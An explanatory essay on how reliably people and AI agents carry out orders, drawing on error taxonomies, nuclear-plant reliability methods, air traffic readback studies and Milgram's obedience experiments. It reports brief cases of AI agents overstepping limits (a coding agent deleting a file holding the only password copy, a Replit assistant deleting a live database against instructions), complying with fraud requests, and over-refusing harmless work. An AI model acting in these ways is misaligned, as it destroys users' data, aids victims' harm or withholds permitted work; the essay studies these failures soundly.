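# How reliably people and AI systems carry out orders, and what that means for delegating tasks to AI

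## What counts as carrying out an order reliably?

Work in hospitals, armies, offices and software firms mostly starts with one party telling another what to do. The person or organisation that gives the order is the *principal*, and whoever carries it out is the *agent*. For most of history agents were people, but principals can now also give orders in ordinary language to a *large language model* (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text to produce text. An LLM connected to software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, can act as well as write, and the combination is an *AI agent*. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world", and mentions research reports, online purchases and software development as typical tasks.

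People and AI agents both sometimes fail to follow orders, and both sometimes follow orders they should have refused. Ezell and colleagues give both failings as reasons today's AI agents are unreliable. The agents tend not to follow instructions, and they also comply with malicious users, for instance by writing fraudulent emails tailored to a victim. Making agents more obedient would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, so any comparison between people and machines has to treat the two separately.

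### The possible outcomes of an order

Suppose a doctor tells a nurse to give a patient 5 mg of a drug at noon. The order is either legitimate or wrongful, and the nurse either carries it out or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The last row of the table adds a fifth case.

| The order | What the agent does | Outcome | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Carries it out | Correct execution | The patient gets 5 mg at noon |
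| Legitimate | Fails to carry it out, or does so wrongly | Execution error if unintended; otherwise usually a violation | The patient gets 50 mg, or nothing |
| Wrongful | Carries it out | Wrongful compliance | The doctor meant 0.5 mg, and the nurse gives the 5 mg on the chart |
| Wrongful | Declines | Justified refusal | The nurse doubts the figure and withholds the dose until the doctor confirms it |
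| Legitimate | Carries it out and does more than it authorised | Exceeding instructions | The patient gets 5 mg at noon, and the nurse also stops another of the patient's drugs |

"Wrongful" covers mistaken orders as well as malicious ones. A doctor who writes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg means no harm and, on reflection, would want the nurse to refuse, so the doctor's own considered wishes settle what the nurse should have done. A fraudster who asks an AI agent for a deceptive email would still want it written, so judging the agent's response requires an outside standard, such as the law or a professional code. People disagree about such standards, so two careful observers can classify the same event differently. Readers can therefore learn little from a published rate of wrongful compliance unless they know whose standard was applied.

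Obedience and reliability differ in the third row. Obedience is a readiness to do what one is told. Reliability, for someone deciding whether to delegate, is a tendency to produce the outcomes in the first and fourth rows. A nurse who gives every dose exactly as written is perfectly obedient, but is unreliable to the extent that doctors write the wrong dose. An agent can also be willing to obey and still get the dose wrong. An agent that refuses everything never commits wrongful compliance, but it is useless. Ezell and colleagues note that when developers reward an AI system for refusing malicious requests, it may start to refuse harmless ones too, which is a milder form of the same problem.

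Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "reliability" more narrowly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study how agents behave under natural variation and incidental faults, and leave out deliberate attacks. They also distinguish tests of whether an AI system complies with harmful requests from measures of the damage it does when it fails at legitimate tasks. This scope is sensible for a measurement project, but a high reliability score of this kind gives no information about the third and fourth rows, so a principal who needs to know about those needs other evidence.

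### When the agent does more than the order said

Exceeding instructions is easy to overlook because the task still gets done. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of the passwords to a live system but has a name that makes it look like a leftover. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, deleted all five. An automatic check for completion would have passed the result because the rubbish was gone.

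They call an action *overeager* if the order did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed beforehand as sensitive. Reading an unimportant file does not count, and neither does a plan the agent never acts on. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between *action overreach*, such as phoning an airport when nobody asked for a call, and *data overreach*, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a travel budget.

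The word "implicitly" is the difficult part, because people who ask for a tidy folder rarely list the files that must be kept. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of scenarios that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of the runs without it. How often an agent exceeds its instructions therefore depends partly on how the user phrases them, and a test that spells out every boundary will make agents look more restrained than they are with ordinary users. A new employee would presumably also overstep less with a detailed manual than with a vague request, though employees can draw on years of knowing what people usually mean.

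### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The table sorts outcomes but doesn't explain their causes. Most of the safety literature on the causes of human error goes back to the British psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by intention. In his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he first asks whether the person intended to act at all. If not, the event is an involuntary movement and doesn't count as an error. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, the error was a *slip* or a *lapse*. If the action went as planned but missed its goal, the plan was probably inadequate, and the error was a *mistake*.

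A nurse following the doctor's order who means to draw up 5 mg but picks up the 50 mg vial has made a slip. A nurse who means to give the dose at noon but goes to help at another bed and forgets has had a lapse. Both nurses had a sound plan but failed to carry it out. The US Institute of Medicine's chapter *Why Do Errors Happen?* distinguishes slips from lapses by whether an onlooker could see them. An onlooker could see someone turn the wrong knob, for example, but not fail to recall something.

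Mistakes can be *rule-based* or *knowledge-based*. A nurse makes a rule-based mistake by applying a familiar rule where it does not fit, such as following the ward's habit of giving noon doses with lunch when this drug needs an empty stomach. If the nurse has never seen the drug before and wrongly reasons that two 2.5 mg slow-release tablets must be equivalent to one ordinary 5 mg tablet, the mistake is knowledge-based. In both cases the nurse does what they intended, which makes a mistake harder for them to notice than a slip.

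A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure, as the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines it. For example, the nurse knows that the ward requires a second person to check the dose, finds nobody free, and gives the drug alone. According to HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), people seldom commit violations out of malice; most want to get the job done despite the constraints on them. HSE calls a violation *routine* when the whole group has come to work that way, *situational* when the pressures of the job make the rule hard to follow (as with the missing second checker), and *exceptional* when someone takes a risk to deal with a rare problem. It cites a study of Dutch railways in which 95% of the workforce thought that they could not finish their work on time if they followed all the rules. Workers in that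 position have in effect received two orders, to follow the rules and to finish on time, and cannot carry out both.

Distinguishing errors from violations matters because they need different remedies. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links violations more closely to attitudes and other social factors, and errors to limits in how people process information. A lecture on the importance of rules won't stop the nurse from picking up the wrong vial again, and clearer labels on the vials won't provide a missing second checker. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, argues more generally that each type of error has its own mechanism and needs its own way of managing the risk.

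Real cases fit the scheme fairly well. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* a nurse recalls giving a patient co-codamol, a compound painkiller, instead of codeine. The patient had taken co-codamol since admission, and the prescription had only just changed to codeine. The nurse saw the new word but was busy and acted out of habit. Of the 22 errors the researchers could classify, 16 were slips or lapses and only one was a violation. However, the nurses were describing their own errors, and people may well talk more freely about inattention than about deliberately ignoring a rule.

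Reason's scheme is harder to apply to an AI agent because it depends on what the agent intended. Ezell and colleagues still borrow from the study of human error, and sort an AI agent's failures by whether it missed an input, misunderstood it, chose a poor action, or carried out the action badly. They use these categories to describe observable behaviour and help investigators form hypotheses, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the process that produced the action.

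It is safest to define a violation without reference to motive, as any departure from an order or procedure that is not a slip. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An investigator can compare the instruction with what the assistant did and rule out a garbled command without settling whether the assistant intended harm or can have intentions at all.

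### What an error rate has to state

An *error rate* is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and whoever measures it should define both before counting. The definition of an opportunity can change the rate severalfold. Suppose a ward gives 200 doses in a day and makes 10 errors, each involving only one of the patient, drug, amount, time or route. The error rate is 5% if each dose counts as one opportunity, but 1% if those five things count as separate opportunities. An error needs to be defined just as carefully, since a dose due at noon and given at 12:10 is late on a strict reading but acceptable on most wards.

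HSE estimates that human actions or omissions contribute to up to 80% of accidents, and *Why Do Errors Happen?* cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's estimate of 60–80%. These well-known figures are percentages of accidents, not of actions, so they are not error rates. They are compatible with people erring once in ten actions or once in a million.

Error rates have to be reported with the severity of the errors, because the same slip can be trivial or fatal. Reason contrasts switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with working a control wrongly in a nuclear power plant, as an operator did at Chernobyl in 1986, and argues that the outcome depends far more on circumstances than on psychology. Studies often leave severity out. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors* reviewed 24 studies, of which only six reported it. Those six used scales ranging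 from two grades to seven, so their results can hardly be combined.

Multiplying frequency by severity and reporting only the product does not help either. Rabanser and colleagues compute such a product for AI agents, counting a minor breach of a constraint as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 10% of tasks then scores the same as one that commits a grave breach in 2.5% (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 × 1), though few principals would consider the two equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues also publish frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

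The last thing to state is *recovery*, the share of errors that someone catches and corrects before they do harm. An agent that errs on 2% of orders but has 90% of those errors corrected in time does less damage than one that errs on 0.5% with none corrected, because the first leaves uncorrected errors in 0.2% of orders and the second in 0.5%.

*Bias* is error that leans in one direction on average, as when a nurse's doses are consistently a little too large. *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgments or runs that should agree, as when two nurses read the same chart and give different doses.

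### Two agents and a thousand orders

Suppose a principal gives 1,000 orders, 10 of them wrongful. Agent A carries out all 1,000 without an execution error. Agent B makes errors on 20 of the 990 legitimate orders, about 2%, and refuses all 10 wrongful ones.

A has fewer failures in total, with 10 against B's 20. It made no execution errors, but it wrongly complied in every case where it could have. To choose between the agents, the principal also needs to know how much harm each kind of failure does. If an execution error does an average harm of *e* and a wrongful compliance does an average harm of *w*, A's failures do a total harm of 10*w* and B's do 20*e*. B is the better choice whenever *w* is more than twice *e*.

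Suppose the orders are routine payments, an error costs £50 to correct, and a wrongful order is a fraudulent invoice for £5,000. A then costs £50,000 and B costs £1,000. If the wrongful orders are instead £20 stationery requests that break a purchasing rule, A costs £200 and B still costs £1,000.

The break-even point also depends on what share of orders are wrongful. In the table, only that share changes, and both agents' habits stay the same.

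| Wrongful orders per 1,000 | A's wrongful compliances | B's execution errors | B is better if a wrongful compliance costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 20 | 20 execution errors |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 execution errors |
| 100 | 100 | about 18 | 0.18 of an execution error |

An office whose orders all come from trusted colleagues is near the top row. An AI agent that takes requests from the public may be near the bottom row. The same agent could therefore work well in the office but be a poor choice for handling public requests.

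Recovery from errors can shift the comparison further toward B. Someone who checks the work against the orders will find some of B's errors but nothing wrong with A's work, which matches every order, including the ten A should have refused. If the checker catches 15 of B's 20 errors with no extra effort, B becomes the better choice once a wrongful compliance does more than half as much harm as an execution error.

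## How often do people get an instruction wrong?

Agent B's 2% error rate in the last example was made up. Engineers often estimate real error rates for people before anyone does the job. These estimates can cover almost any task, but they rely heavily on judgement. In a few occupations, researchers have counted errors as people worked. These counts are more reliable, though they can differ many times over because researchers disagree about what an error is.

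### Breaking a task into steps

Anyone assessing the safety of a nuclear plant has to allow for pumps that fail and operators who open the wrong valve. *Human reliability analysis* estimates the probability of the operators' errors. The first widely used method was the Technique for Human Error-Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He and H. E. Guttmann described it in a 1983 handbook.

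An analyst using THERP starts with a failure that matters, such as a tank losing its ventilation, and lists what people must do to prevent it. The analyst splits that work into small steps and asks how each one could go wrong. Someone might skip the step, choose the wrong control, act too late or do things in the wrong order. The analyst then arranges the steps in a tree that branches at each step into success and failure. Each failure branch gets a probability, taken from the handbook's data, accident records, simulations or expert opinion and adjusted for working conditions. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence, and adding the results for all the paths that end in failure gives the chance that the whole task fails.

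Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps has a 0.3% chance of going wrong, and any one error spoils the result, the task fails about 6% of the time (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Checks bring the figure down further. One THERP analysis estimated a 0.003 chance that a maintenance worker would wrongly connect emergency ventilation to processing tanks after an earthquake. A second maintenance worker and a tank operator could each notice the error, but the analysts gave each a 0.5 chance of missing it, because THERP's formulas account for one person's failure making a colleague's more likely. Whoever read the flow indicator had a 0.15 chance of missing it too. On those figures, the probability that the worker makes the error and everyone misses it is 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15, or about 1 in 9,000.

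### Multiplying for bad conditions

THERP takes a lot of work. In the mid-1980s J. C. Williams introduced a quicker method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which is still widely used in Britain. Instead of splitting the task up, the analyst picks the closest match from a list of general task types. Each type has a *nominal* error probability, meaning the probability under good conditions. The analyst then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

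P = P₀ × [(M₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

P₀ is the nominal probability, M is the most a condition can multiply the chance of error by, and A is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies. If time pressure can make an error at most ten times as likely, and the analyst thinks half of that effect applies, the factor is (10 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5. An absent condition has an A of 0 and a factor of 1, so it doesn't change the probability.

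In a published example, an engineer estimates how likely a plant operator is to fail to isolate a bypass route when the procedure requires it. The operator is fairly inexperienced, usually departs from the procedure, and doesn't know the hazards this creates. There is talk of the plant closing, and local managers want to keep it running although it badly needs maintenance. The engineer classes the task as changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, which has a nominal error probability of 0.003. The engineer then accounts for five conditions that apply to this case.

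| Condition | Largest multiplier (M) | How fully it applies (A) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The right technique is the opposite of the usual one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Misjudging the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The estimated probability of error is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12 = 0.27, or more than one in four attempts, compared with 3 in 1,000 under good conditions. The largest factor, 6.0, comes from the operator's habit of doing the job another way, so retraining would help far more than raising morale.

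The estimate depends heavily on the column of judgements. If the engineer thought that the operator's old habit only half applied, its factor would fall from 6.0 to 3.5 and the estimate to 0.16. If all five conditions applied in full, the estimate would be 0.65.

Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and a third technique in a series of papers in 1996 and 1997, and found HEART reasonably accurate and not clearly better or worse than the other two. Three problems remain. Williams never fully released the data behind his multipliers, so outsiders can't check them. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions act independently, but the operator in the example probably misjudges the risk partly because of inexperience, so the engineer may have counted one weakness twice. And analysts who apply THERP to the same task have reached widely different answers. These methods are better at showing which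 conditions to fix than at predicting whether an error rate will be 1% or 3%.

### Repeating an order back

Air traffic control allows something closer to a direct count, because controllers give orders by radio and the authorities keep the tapes. When a controller tells a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, for example, the pilot repeats the altitude and gives the flight's call sign, which is called a *readback*. The controller checks the readback, which is called a *hearback*, and corrects any difference. A pilot who repeats the order wrongly makes a readback error, and a controller who doesn't correct it makes a hearback error.

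The procedure takes a few seconds and can catch a misunderstanding before the aircraft has gone far. It works only if the pilot repeats the order instead of answering "roger", and if the controller isn't too distracted by the next aircraft to listen.

*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) examined 47 hours of tape from eight US centres that handle aircraft between airports. The tapes contained 3,576 clearances, which are instructions to turn, climb, change radio frequency and so on. Pilots made 27 errors when reading these back, or 0.76% of clearances, and the controllers missed three of the errors. In one of those three cases, the controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller went on to give the local air pressure. In another, the pilot read back a speed of 200 knots as 300 and also got a pressure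 setting wrong. The controller corrected only the pressure setting, which came last in the readback.

Pilots also made 51 requests for controllers to repeat all or part of a message, almost twice the number of errors pilots made. Cardosi regards each request as an error averted, because some pilots who are unsure instead read back their best guess and rely on the controller to catch any mistake.

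Control towers, which handle take-offs and landings, had an even lower rate. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) found 19 readback errors in 8,444 messages, about 0.2%, of which controllers missed seven. However, pilots repeated all or part of only 65% of the tower messages, compared with 83% of the en route clearances. Most of the other replies were a "roger" or a click of the microphone, which would not reveal that a pilot had misheard the order. The true difference between towers and en route centres may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

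*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) found nearly the same error rate in ten hours of tape, more than 20 years after the en route study. Pilots made nine errors in 1,169 clearances and instructions, or 0.77%, and controllers missed two of the errors. Eight of the nine involved radio frequencies. The agreement between the studies is partly luck, since nine errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.35% and 1.5%. Cardosi worked on both studies, and they probably counted errors in much the same way.

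A readback can be accurate even when the order is wrong. If a controller means to say 12,000 feet but says 2,000, the pilot can correctly read back 2,000, and a nurse can correctly repeat a dangerous dose. Such errors by the person giving the order aren't rare. Lennertz and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of reports from Kansas City, many of which concerned aircraft that had lost radio contact. According to the reports, the controller failed to give a new frequency in 22% of those cases and gave the wrong one in 14%, while the pilot was at fault in 13%, for instance for misunderstanding the frequency or dialling it wrongly. The reports may not be representative, but in this set controllers caused more of the problems than pilots did.

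An order can also reach the wrong agent. In the tower study, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer aircraft to land, but the pilot of the other one accepted the clearance. The nearer aircraft landed without incident. Still, when two call signs sound so alike, a controller can easily miss the wrong flight number in a readback.

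### From under 1% to 71%

Other researchers have reported far higher error rates for the same kind of work. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (*The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, 2006) studied about 50 hours of recordings from five of the busiest US facilities that guide aircraft into and out of airports. Pilots made at least one error when reading back 688 of 11,159 messages (6.2%). Controllers left 92% of the 723 errors uncorrected.

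Most of the gap comes from the scoring. Prinzo and colleagues compared each readback with the official phraseology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, and counted missing words and digits as errors. If a controller told a pilot to reduce speed to "two one zero knots" until a certain point, a reply of "two ten" and the name of the point counted as an error because the pilot had left out "knots". Omissions made up 64% of the errors. When the researchers scored more leniently and forgave many of the omissions, the error rate fell from 6.2% to 1.3%.

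The scoring also explains much of the 92%. Controllers corrected only 8 of 461 omissions, and they had little reason to correct more. They can see the aircraft on their screens, they know what they asked for, and every correction takes up time on a crowded frequency. According to the study, visitors to control rooms often hear a controller whisper "close enough" after a faulty readback.

Pilots reading back instructions substituted one number for another 128 times, and controllers corrected 38 of those errors, or 30%. Controllers may have noticed some of the other 90 and judged them harmless, but they may also have missed many, and nobody can tell from the tapes which were which. They corrected a much smaller share of serious errors than controllers did in the en route studies, where the figures were 24 of 27 and seven of nine.

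The same team then applied its method to 51 hours of recordings of en route traffic. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot Readback Performance*, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) judged about 71% of pilots' responses faulty. About 67% of all responses only left something out, and about 4% contained a number or other item that the pilot had changed or put in the wrong order. The rate at which pilots repeat instructions wrongly is therefore about 71% if omissions count as errors and about 4% if they don't.

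Even the 4% is about five times the 1993 rate. The two teams may also have used different criteria for substitutions. The later recordings came only from busy periods and from facilities with many international flights, while about half of the 1993 tapes came from periods of moderate traffic. The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed, so we can't tell from them whether pilots became less accurate between 1993 and 2006.

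A hospital's error rate can change just as sharply depending on whether late doses count as errors. Suppose eight of 200 doses are the wrong drug or the wrong amount, and another 100 are correct but more than half an hour late. The error rate is 4% if lateness doesn't count and 54% if it does. A delay hardly matters for a daily vitamin but can be dangerous for insulin, so a sensible count would set a different time limit for each drug. If one ward counts late doses and another doesn't, a manager who compares their error rates might discipline the wrong nurses.

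### Longer orders and busier people

The studies agree more on what makes errors likely than on how common they are. In the 1993 study, Cardosi counted the pieces of information in each clearance. An instruction to fly a heading of 090 counted as one piece, and an instruction to turn left to 090 counted as two, because the pilot could also turn the wrong way. Pilots made errors on 0.4% of clearances with one piece, 0.7% of those with three and 1.4% of those with four. Clearances with five or more pieces made up 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of the errors. Cardosi advised controllers to put no more than four pieces of information in a message the pilot isn't expecting.

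Some increase in errors is inevitable, since a message with four parts gives the pilot four chances to get something wrong. Prinzo and colleagues sorted the terminal-area messages by the number of topics they covered, such as heading, altitude and speed. Dividing each error rate by the number of topics gives a rough rate per topic, which shows whether errors rise faster than the number of topics.

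| Topics in the message | Readbacks with an error | Errors per topic, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 6.4% |

Among messages with up to three topics, longer ones produce more errors only because they contain more to get wrong. With a fourth topic, the error rate per topic more than doubles. This fits what psychologists know about short-term memory, which holds a handful of items for a few seconds unless the person rehearses them. Splitting a four-part order into two shorter ones should therefore reduce errors overall and make each message easier to check.

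Message length mattered only for pilots approaching an airport. Departing pilots coped about equally well with messages of any length. Pilots on approach are also flying the aircraft, running checklists and listening for their call sign, so they have less attention to spare for a long message.

Message length had little effect on errors in the towers. Pilots read back all or part of 80% of the messages with nine or more pieces of information, and made no errors in doing so. Cardosi suggests this is because tower messages are often predictable. A pilot who knows the airport can treat a familiar taxi route as one item instead of six, and may have heard other aircraft receive the same instructions a minute earlier.

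Familiarity can also cause errors. One controller told a pilot to change to runway 16 left, and the pilot, who had been expecting 16 right, read back "one six right". The mental hospital nurse in the previous section likewise gave co-codamol instead of codeine out of habit after the order had changed. HEART applies a multiplier of 6 when someone has to reverse a usual technique, which is a similar situation. Principals should take particular care over an order that differs from the usual one in only one detail.

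### How many errors get through

A principal cares more about how often an agent's misunderstandings go uncorrected than about how often they occur. The next table counts only errors of substance. For the terminal-area study, it counts wrong numbers but not missing words.

| Study | Errors per 100 messages | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route, 1993 | 0.76 | 89% | 1 in about 1,200 messages |
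| Cardosi, towers, 1994 | 0.23 | 63% | 1 in about 1,200 messages |
| Prinzo and colleagues, terminal area, 2006 | 1.1 | 30% | 1 in about 120 messages |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route, 2017 | 0.77 | 78% | 1 in about 580 messages |

Pilots talking to tower controllers made fewer errors than the en route pilots in the 1993 study, but controllers caught a smaller share of them, so uncorrected errors were about as common. Terminal-area pilots made somewhat more errors than the 1993 en route pilots, but ten times as many went uncorrected. Differences in checking can therefore matter more than differences in the agents' accuracy. However, the counts are small, and the figure in the last column for each en route study is based on only two or three errors.

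An uncorrected readback error does not always lead to harm. In one tower case, a controller told a pilot to take off from runway 12 on a heading of 135, and the pilot read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error but later saw the aircraft going the wrong way and corrected its course. A pilot can also read back the wrong number but follow the correct instruction. The researchers listened to tapes and did not follow each flight, so their figures are rates of misunderstanding, not of aircraft in the wrong place.

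Judging by these counts, trained professionals get short, standard orders wrong about 0.2% to 1.3% of the time, or up to 4% with busy traffic and stricter scoring. HEART's starting value of 0.3% for a routine procedure is in the same range, though it describes failures to carry out a task rather than slips in repeating an order. Most orders outside aviation are longer and vaguer, and few agents have to repeat them back. Office staff therefore probably misunderstand requests more often than pilots do, and a principal who never asks for a readback may not discover a misunderstanding until they see the work.

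## When do people obey orders they should refuse?

An agent who has understood an order still has to decide whether to carry it out. Most research on that decision goes back to experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Depending on the situation, between 2.5% and 92.5% of his participants went along with hurting someone as far as the experiment allowed. Recordings of the sessions suggest that the people who obeyed to the end were worse than the others at following the rest of their instructions.

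### Milgram's experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they had volunteered for a study of memory. Each man met an accomplice of Milgram's who posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accomplice the "learner", who was then strapped to a chair in the next room. The teacher was told to read out pairs of words, test the learner on them and give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The last two labels on the machine were "Danger: Severe Shock" and "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but the teacher didn't know that and had been given a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

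At 300 volts, the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer and continue. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts, or *prods*, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The session ended if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) went all the way to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Many sweated, trembled and stuttered. The men could keep their $4.50 payment even if they stopped, so they had less to lose by refusing than most employees do.

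Hardly anyone had expected this. Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students and asked how many people in 100 would reach 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2 and the highest was 3. An organisation that asks its staff whether they would refuse a wrongful order should probably not rely heavily on their answers.

### What made people stop

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, and found that 323 of 740 participants (43.6%) reached 450 volts. The rates varied widely between versions.

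| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The participant reads the questions and someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| The learner protests aloud from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| The experimenter leaves and can only be phoned | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
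| Two experimenters give conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| The learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The bottom row shows that almost no participants went to the maximum without an order, so it is hard to argue that they wanted to hurt the learner. Participants also obeyed when the order spared the learner. In one of the two versions that Haslam, Loughnan and Perry left out, the learner asked to continue and the experimenter said to stop, and all 20 participants stopped.

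The samples were small, so modest differences between versions mean little. When Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, 26 of 40 participants obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second. That 15-percentage-point gap is as large as the one usually cited as evidence that people obeyed less when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry found no reliable effect of the setting's prestige after accounting for the other factors.

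Participants who only read out the questions almost always stayed to the end, which suggests that someone who prepares the paperwork for a wrongful order is less likely to object than the person who has to carry it out. Splitting a job among several people could therefore remove a safeguard. Obedience fell from 62.5% to 10% when two colleagues refused, but rose only to 72.5% when two colleagues urged the participant on.

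Researchers still dispute how many participants believed the shocks were real. According to Milgram, nearly all did, and they rated the last shocks as extremely painful. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry point to signs that many were sceptical. A participant who had guessed that the learner was acting did nothing wrong by continuing, so the true rate of wrongful compliance may be lower than the rate in the table.

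### Would people still obey?

For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer repeat the full experiment. In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger published a partial replication that ended at 150 volts. In several of Milgram's versions, the learner first demands to be let out at 150 volts, and more participants quit there than at any other point. Someone who is ready to go past 150 volts has therefore passed the point where people were most likely to quit, although Burger's method can't show how many would have continued to 450.

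*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) describes a Polish experiment with Burger's shortened procedure, in which 36 of 40 people (90%) pressed all ten switches. Another 40 people first taught the learner the words, which was meant to make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. In that group, 31 (77.5%) pressed every switch, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed the learner's demand for release at 150 volts, which probably made it easier to go on.

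Other laboratories use real but mildly painful shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, Caspar (2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers tested over several years (3.3%) disobeyed orders, 21 of them to spare the other person. A mild shock to someone who has agreed to take part is much less serious than 450 volts, so some of these volunteers may reasonably have thought the orders were acceptable. Researchers have also begun to run versions of Milgram's procedure on LLMs.

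### Obedient participants broke more of the rules

Milgram's order had several parts, but he scored only whether participants pressed the shock switches. For each wrong answer, the participant, acting as teacher, had to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. The experimenter rehearsed these steps with each participant, said it was very important to follow them exactly, and left printed instructions on the desk. Anyone who pressed all 30 switches counted as obedient, however badly they did the other steps.

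In a 2026 paper in *Political Psychology*, David Kaposi and David Sumeghy scored all five steps of the procedure in 136 complete recordings of Milgram's experiments, taken from four versions close to the standard one. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that none of the obedient participants followed the procedure from start to finish. They always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences. Participants who eventually refused broke it in 30.6% of the sequences they completed before refusing.

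Some of these violations were omissions, such as not announcing the voltage. In others, the participant performed a step in a way that defeated its purpose. The most frequent violation in obedient sessions was reading the next question while the learner was still screaming. The learner couldn't hear it, so he was bound to fail and receive another shock. Robbins reports in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that obedient participants talked over the learner in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with 9.4% for disobedient participants. Seven of the disobedient participants committed no violations before they refused.

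Timing could account for part of the gap between 48.4% and 30.6%. Both groups made few violations early on and many more once the learner began to protest. Obedient participants stayed longer, so more of their sequences came from the difficult part of the session. If everyone broke the procedure in 20% of the first ten sequences and 60% of the later ones, someone who quit after 15 shocks would average 33% and someone who gave all 30 would average 47%, even though the two behaved identically while both were taking part. Timing is a harder explanation to apply to the figures for talking over the learner, because Robbins notes that obedient participants did this more often at every point where the learner protested.

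Kaposi and Sumeghy also use "violation" for any failure to complete a step properly, including what James Reason would have called lapses, such as when a frightened person forgets to announce a voltage. The tapes don't show which omissions were deliberate, and the possible causes Petrova lists include stress, forgetfulness and coping.

Despite these reservations, the recordings undermine the idea that obedient people are good at following instructions. The participants who carried out the wrongful part of the order most fully were careless with the legitimate parts, including the one that would have helped the learner improve. Those who refused had, on average, been more careful. A manager can't assume that a subordinate who never says no will get the details right, and may be wrong to treat one who objects as unreliable.

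### Why did they go on?

Milgram's own explanation was that people under an authority can enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. They concentrate on doing the task well, lose sight of its consequences and feel that the authority is responsible for what happens.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants were more willing than Milgram believed. In their account, called *engaged followership*, people obey when they identify with the experimenter and the cause of science, and refuse when they identify more with the learner.

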